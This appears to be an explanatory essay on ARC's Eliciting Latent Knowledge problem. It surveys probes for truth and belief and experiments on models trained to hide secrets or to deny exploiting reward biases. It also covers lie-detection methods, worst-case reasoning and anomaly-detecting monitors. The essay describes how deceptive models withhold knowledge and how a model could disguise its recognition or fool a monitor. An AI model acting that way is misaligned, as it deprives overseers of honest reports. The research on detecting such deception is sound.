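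In these models, a probe can read a character's belief, true or false, from a single linear direction, so it wouldn't need to simulate a person. This weakens the reply that a small probe is too simple to do so. *Agentic Large Language Models*, an overview published in October 2026, reports that such representations of others' beliefs seem to become better and more reliable with larger models and with training to follow instructions. It also describes them as fragile, because they change with details of the prompt that shouldn't matter, while the representation of what is true in the story stays fairly stable.

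Zhu and colleagues trained probes on both versions of each story, with a separate set of labels for each question, so they didn't test which answer a probe would learn if the labels fit both. The experiment most relevant to ARC's problem would train a probe only on versions where Noor sees the swap, so that the labels for truth and belief agree, and then test it on the other versions. A probe on a randomly chosen head would probably give the true answer, since far more heads carry that answer than Noor's. A probe on one of the middle-layer heads that carry both could give either answer.

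*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* also separates truth from belief, using historical figures. It compares statements that are false today but that a figure would have believed with falsehoods on the same topics that the figure would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have believed that a luminous ether carries light. The researchers trained a linear probe on ordinary true and false statements, then applied it to Llama 3.3 70B while the model played one of 15 historical figures.

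After fine-tuning on 300 answers in character, the model identified itself as the character 98.4% of the time. But the probe's scores for falsehoods the character believed rose by only 0.05, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. The probe evidently wasn't measuring the beliefs of whoever the model was speaking for.

But those falsehoods ended up at 0.43, so they must have been at about 0.38 before the role-play began. Statements that are true today and were already accepted at the time scored 0.86. Even before the role-play, then, a probe for truth scored errors that many people once believed well above the average falsehood. The researchers warn that their probes may partly track how coherent or likely a statement is, and a once-popular error is both coherent and common in old books.

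*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes the "truth" that language models encode linearly as consistency with the majority of the examples in their training data. A probe for this kind of truth would repeat any mistake that most writers make, but it would look accurate on questions whose answers are well known, because most writers get those right.

*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) trained probes on standard collections of true and false statements, then applied them to answers the model had written itself. The probes seemed to track the model's own judgement of an answer rather than whether the answer was correct, and their readings helped to predict whether the model would take the answer back. This is a defect if the probe is meant to check facts, but it is the kind of honesty that ARC asks of a reporter.

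### Knowledge that models hold back

In the most recent experiments, the false answer comes from the model itself, not from a mistaken observer. The model has learned something that its output denies, and researchers try to recover that information.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to act on a secret but never admit it. One gave advice suited to a woman but, when asked, claimed not to know the user's sex. Another gave hints about a secret word but would not state it. To confirm that a model had the secret, the researchers gave it tasks it could do well only by using the secret. A weaker language model then acted as an auditor and tried to guess the secret using various tools.

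Tools that read the activations consistently helped the auditor. For instance, concepts related to women were active inside the advice-giving model while it denied knowing the user's sex. The most effective tools instead began the model's reply with words like "My secret is:" and let it continue. This works because these models learned to withhold the secret in one role, as an assistant replying to a question. A predictor that has never learned to talk about rigged cameras would have no withheld statement for this method to draw out.

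Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, came closer to a reporter in ARC's sense. They added extra weights, which they could switch on after the model had replied, to a finished model. With these weights on, the model reviews its reply and generates a report in ordinary language on whether it did anything wrong. They tested this on a version of Llama-3.3-70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented biases in its reward and to deny doing so. One such bias was a preference for mentioning the populations of countries.

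That model disclosed none of this when asked directly. The added "honest persona" correctly identified 96.6% of the biased replies and 95.3% of the clean ones. An ordinary copy of Llama, which was given the replies but had never learned the biases, correctly identified 46.1% of the biased replies and 98.3% of the clean ones. This copy serves as an outside observer, like the footage-only control suggested earlier for the SmartVault. Averaged over the two kinds of reply, the honest persona was right 96% of the time and the observer 72%.

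Hidden knowledge can't explain the whole difference, though, because Dietz and colleagues had trained the honest persona to review replies but not the observer. A fairer observer would be an ordinary Llama with the same training. The written reviews are stronger evidence of hidden knowledge. They often named the invented biases, which the training reviews had never mentioned and an outsider could not have known about.

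Another of their results bears on whether labels from checkable cases carry over. They left out every training topic related to exploiting rewards and kept seven others, such as fabricated statistics. The persona still averaged 96.0% accuracy, so honest reporting did extend from topics where they could supply the answers to the one they had held back. In a more faithful test of reading a network as it is, the added weights were active only during the review, so the persona had to work from the activations the model had originally produced. Accuracy then fell to between 85% and 87%.

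The secrets in these experiments were all planted. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) wanted a case that had not been built for research, so in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* they used Chinese language models that avoid or misstate facts about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. Qwen3 models often give false answers about these subjects but occasionally give true ones, which shows that they have the information. The researchers wrote 90 test questions and collected more than 1,500 facts from GPT-4.1-mini, an uncensored model, to check the answers against.

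Casademunt and colleagues found that a censored model can judge its own false answers about as well as an uncensored one can. A linear probe trained on unrelated true and false statements came close to this with less computation, so a probe can usually classify the official version as false without training on political questions. However, no method removed all the false answers. The researchers also preferred questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully to ones they always refused, so the test favours knowledge that is only loosely suppressed.

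Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, borrows a police technique. An investigator shows a suspect the real murder weapon among several others and watches for a stronger reaction to it. Dingeto gives a model a multiple-choice question and reads its activations at the end of each option. From questions the model has answered correctly, he computes a direction

$$w = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{K}|}\sum_{q\in\mathcal{K}}\Big(x_{q,c(q)} - \frac{1}{k_q-1}\sum_{j\neq c(q)} x_{q,j}\Big),$$

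where $\mathcal{K}$ is the set of those questions, $k_q$ is the number of options for question $q$, $x_{q,j}$ is the vector for option $j$, and $c(q)$ is the correct option. In words, $w$ is the average difference between the right option and the wrong ones. On a new question, the option whose vector has the largest product with $w$ is the one that the model seems to recognise.

Dingeto then instructed models to hide what they knew. Across eight models from five families, the method picked the right option 70% to 87% of the time. On questions that the models couldn't answer even when they tried, it managed 28% to 40%, and guessing would give 25%. When developers had removed knowledge from a model with "unlearning" methods, the reading fell to the level of a question it had never been able to answer. The method can therefore help to distinguish a model that won't answer from one that can't.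 (Retraining can sometimes restore such knowledge, so a low reading doesn't prove that it has gone for good.)

One of Dingeto's checks supports the same conclusion as the Alice and Bob experiments. An ordinary probe scored 0.985, but its score fell to chance when Dingeto separated the model's output from what the model knew, which showed that the probe had been reading the output. The method based on comparing options passed the same check. Adding $w$ to a wrong option also made one model choose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions, so the model makes some use of what the method reads.

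Dingeto limits his claim to models not trained to evade the test, since a model that learned to disguise its recognition could defeat it. His questions also come from standard exams, whose answer keys people wrote, so the option a model recognises as correct is also the one people accept. The method can therefore show that a model is hiding an answer its testers already have, but it can't show whether the same direction would identify a truth they didn't expect.

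## Whether the worst case is the right standard

The best probe that Mallen and colleagues trained recovered 75% of the performance gap on Bob's hardest questions. That is a good result for someone comparing methods, but the method fails by ARC's standard.

### Why ARC assumes the worst

Christiano and colleagues worry that a method may fail soon after AI systems reach human ability, especially if it works only while the systems can't outsmart people. That failure is hard to study in advance because the systems that would show it don't exist yet. A human simulator might fail without warning, since its first false answer would look correct.

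According to Christiano and colleagues, people who expect AI safety to work out in practice usually assume one of two things. Some think honest reporting will be easy even for arbitrarily intelligent systems. Others think developers can manage with weaker systems, trained on tasks that people can split into checkable pieces, until those systems help find something better. ARC wants a method that works even if both groups are wrong. It also argues that a failed search would help, because the optimists would learn what to measure and how far to trust their methods.

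In the 2021 report, Christiano gave a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. In *My research methodology* he gave a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy for which nobody can tell a plausible story of disastrous failure. He also thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and only empirical work would matter, so he wanted theoretical and empirical research to continue in parallel.

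### What is searching for the failure

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, lists several reasons for worst-case thinking in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, and two of them are easy to confuse. One is that something is optimising against you. If a misaligned AI proposes plans and ten clever people look for the catch, the AI will probably find a plan whose catch they miss, however rare such plans are. The other is that most of the available options are bad. Gradient descent doesn't optimise for danger, so if half of the networks it might find are safe, the chance of getting a safe one is 50%. The risk then depends on how common dangerous networks are, and showing that one exists proves little. Shlegeris admits that he had been mixing up these arguments until shortly before he wrote the post.

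His distinction separates the two halves of ARC's standard, honesty on every input and honesty with every predictor. The SmartVault's AI searches for the plan with the best-looking forecast, so it will tend to find any input that fools the reporter. Suppose the reporter catches 90% of tampering plans, and the search considers 50 of them. If the reporter's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one plan gets past it is

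$$1 - 0.9^{50} \approx 99.5\%.$$

An average over plans is therefore a poor guide to the vault's safety, and a worst-case standard over inputs makes sense. But ordinarily nothing searches for the predictor that will defeat a training strategy. A strategy that gave an honest reporter for 99 predictors out of 100 would fail ARC's test and still be very valuable. (This changes if the predictor is itself trying to hide what it knows.)

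Shlegeris gives the better argument for covering every predictor, which he takes from cryptography. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, although usually nobody is listening, because a method that is secure under this assumption also works in easier conditions. Someone who reasons this way can agree that a Bayes-net predictor is far-fetched and still want a solution that covers it. But they can't conclude from this argument that ordinary training will probably produce a human simulator.

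Another of his reasons concerns where effort does most good. Let $p$ be the chance that things go well, and suppose it is a logistic function of the progress made, $a$, minus the difficulty of the problem, $d$:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-d)}}, \qquad \frac{dp}{da} = p(1-p).$$

A little more progress raises $p$ at a rate of 0.25 per unit when $p$ is 50%, but only about 0.01 when $p$ is 99%. Someone who is fairly optimistic should therefore work on situations that are worse than they expect. Shlegeris credits Mary Phuong with distinguishing when to believe that things will go badly from when to work on cases where they do. The logistic argument is only about what to work on.

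### Objections to the standard

Many people object that ARC's hypothetical predictors are nothing like trained networks. Besides the replies in the 2021 report, Christiano argues in *My research methodology* that he has seen no safety method that works because a network is complicated. A bigger, messier network is more likely to have some part that is easy to understand, but less likely to be easy to understand throughout. This reply is strong if the reporter must answer any question, but weaker if it only has to say whether the diamond is safe, since one readable part might be enough. ARC concedes on its website that its approach may completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic models. A linear direction for truth, if it proved reliable, would be an example of such structure.

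Another objection is that the task is impossible because any algorithm will fail under some conditions. Christiano calls feasibility one of his biggest concerns and says his 50% estimate comes largely from "a soup of optimistic intuitions". His most concrete argument is that in mathematics and theoretical computer science, people surprisingly often either solve a problem or learn why they can't. Finding a simple case where every method fails would also be useful, because researchers could learn from it which assumptions about real networks a workable method needs.

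The worst-case standard is useful to a researcher choosing a problem. It doesn't help a developer who has to choose between probes this year, because a pass-or-fail standard can't rank methods that all fail it. Christiano and colleagues don't apply it in that situation either. If they had to deal with a powerful system at short notice, they would combine many imperfect reporters.

Many machine learning researchers have also told ARC's team that theoretical work on AI safety gets too little feedback and is only loosely connected to real risks. Christiano and colleagues share many of these concerns, but think that trying to make each counterexample precise gives them enough feedback.

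One of Christiano's examples shows how this can work. He imagined a predictor that simulates the world atom by atom and reads the camera's data straight off the simulation, without working out how atoms relate to familiar objects. He then noticed that the story was inconsistent, because the computer running the simulation was part of the world and couldn't simulate itself in such detail. So he replaced the atoms with a simpler but still alien model of the world, and the original difficulty returned.

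This kind of feedback can show that a case is incoherent, but not how common a coherent case is, which Christiano leaves to experiments. He expects convincing arguments and years of failed attempts to find a flaw, rather than a literal proof of safety. He also expects the amount of applied work to eventually far exceed the amount of theoretical work, even if the theory succeeds.

### What ARC did next

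Christiano and colleagues had hoped that by the end of 2022 they would be well on the way to a solution or a clear sense of why the problem is hard. In November 2022, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposed a different approach, which doesn't need a reporter that can answer every question. Researchers would collect cases in which the diamond looks safe and is safe, then explain, in terms of the predictor's weights and inputs, why it forecasts a diamond in those cases. When the predictor also forecasts a diamond for a new plan, they would check whether the same explanation accounts for that forecast.

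Suppose the camera shows a diamond because light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief rigs the camera, the picture no longer comes from that light. The explanation also fails if the thief leaves an atom-for-atom replica. A diamond normally stays the same because small disturbances don't rearrange its atoms, whereas the theft is a huge disturbance that someone has carefully reversed by leaving the replica.

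The plan needs a definition of "explanation", which ARC didn't have. It was looking for one in what it calls heuristic arguments, which are weaker than proofs and open to revision. A comment on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* describes the core idea as choosing which parts of a system to treat as noise or as independent of one another. ARC also thought there was a good chance that nobody could find the explanations by any method.

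Explanations might also help estimate the probability of events too rare to appear in a sample. Estimating a one-in-a-million probability to within about 10% takes roughly 100 million random samples. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimated a network's average output without running any inputs through it. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a network in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer. They started from the known distribution of the inputs and approximated how each layer changes it, tracking means, covariances and, for more precision, higher-order statistics.

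For a network of width $n$ and fixed depth, sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ to reach a typical error of $\varepsilon$. The best method of Wu and colleagues takes time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$ if $\varepsilon$ is small enough. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of width 256, it outperformed sampling by a factor of more than 100 in some cases, and its advantage grew as events became rarer. However, these networks had random weights, so they contained no learned knowledge to elicit.

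In 2026 Christiano returned to ARC as executive director. In *Returning to ARC* he estimates a 20–30% chance that existing safety methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and calls ARC's approach the most promising single backup plan. The approach depends on two assumptions. The first, which he thinks very likely, is that everything a network does has a good explanation. The second, to which he gives less than even odds, is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour by training. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time, and thinks that if the plan fails, there is a significant chance of knowing within 6 to 12 months.

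Christiano's 50% from 2021 was the chance that a solution exists, and the 10% is the chance that ARC will find one in time, so the lower figure doesn't mean that he has revised the earlier one. The argument has shifted, however, to the value of having a backup plan, which grows in proportion to the chance that ordinary methods fail. Experiments on real systems can raise or lower that estimate. Christiano now also thinks that the large majority of work on AI alignment should be building scientific understanding, and that he underrated it in 2016.

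### Matching the standard to the use

A claim about what a network encodes needs comparisons. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) recommends comparing a large model's resemblance to people with that of simpler baselines and altered versions of the model, then disabling parts of the model to see whether its behaviour changes as the theory predicts. The same kind of evidence suits a claim that a layer encodes parts of speech. An equally good probe score on an untrained network would weaken that claim far more than the probe's failure on one odd sentence.

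A good average score can still mislead a descriptive researcher. Many researchers fit linear weights to bring a network's representations closer to human judgements, and *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) warns that the best-fitting model after this step may not be the right one. The researcher can deal with this by testing rival models on cases where their predictions differ, whereas imagining every possible network wouldn't help.

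Evaluating a monitor requires two error rates, how often it raises false alarms and how often it misses tampering. An operator can set its threshold so that it raises an alarm on 1% of ordinary cases, and a test on 10,000 such cases would show the true rate to within about 0.2 percentage points. Measuring how often the monitor misses tampering requires examples of tampering, and the result applies only to similar tampering.

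Whether a 1% false-alarm rate is acceptable depends on how rare tampering is. If one plan in 10,000 involves tampering and the monitor catches 90% of those, a million plans produce 90 genuine alarms and about 10,000 false ones. That may be fine if people can investigate each alarm with little effort. The Alignment Research Center notes that an alarm may not be enough when a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe, or when nobody can judge the flagged case properly. The false-alarm rate may also rise in use. Vaniver, commenting on Christiano's post, thought the typical important case looks more like "wanting to do things for unusual reasons". If so, a monitor that flags unusual reasons might stop many good plans. Johnston and colleagues think current anomaly detectors may be effective where the stakes are low.

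The SmartVault's owner needs something closer to a guarantee to rely on answers that nobody can check, and testing alone can't provide it. Showing with 95% confidence that a reporter lies less than once in a million answers would take about three million independent test cases with no lies, all correctly labelled and all drawn from the situations where the owner will use the reporter. The search for good-looking plans also changes which situations the reporter will face. The owner therefore needs an argument that covers untested cases, so ARC's standard is appropriate here. The argument could still make assumptions about real networks, as long as experiments support them.

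Real cases chosen to be hard can test those assumptions, and ARC's list of experiments includes several. In one, an attacker plants a hidden trigger in a network after the defender has committed to a detection method, so the defender faces a real adversary. Another uses behaviour that a language model can produce for different reasons. For example, a character in a story might give a wrong answer because the model lacks the knowledge to answer correctly, or because it predicts that the character would lack it. ARC also suggests small grid worlds with a diamond, a robber and sensors, but expects these to be easy because it sees little reason why a human simulator would be easier to learn there than a direct translator.

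Researchers can also experiment on real networks to estimate how common bad reporters are, by training the same kind of probe many times and counting the failures. This frequency is what matters in Shlegeris's argument about training. When Farquhar and colleagues did this with CCS, almost half of the probes gave Alice's wrong answers about companies. If a method produced no such probe in 300 independent runs, its failure rate on that kind of network and question would probably be below 1%.
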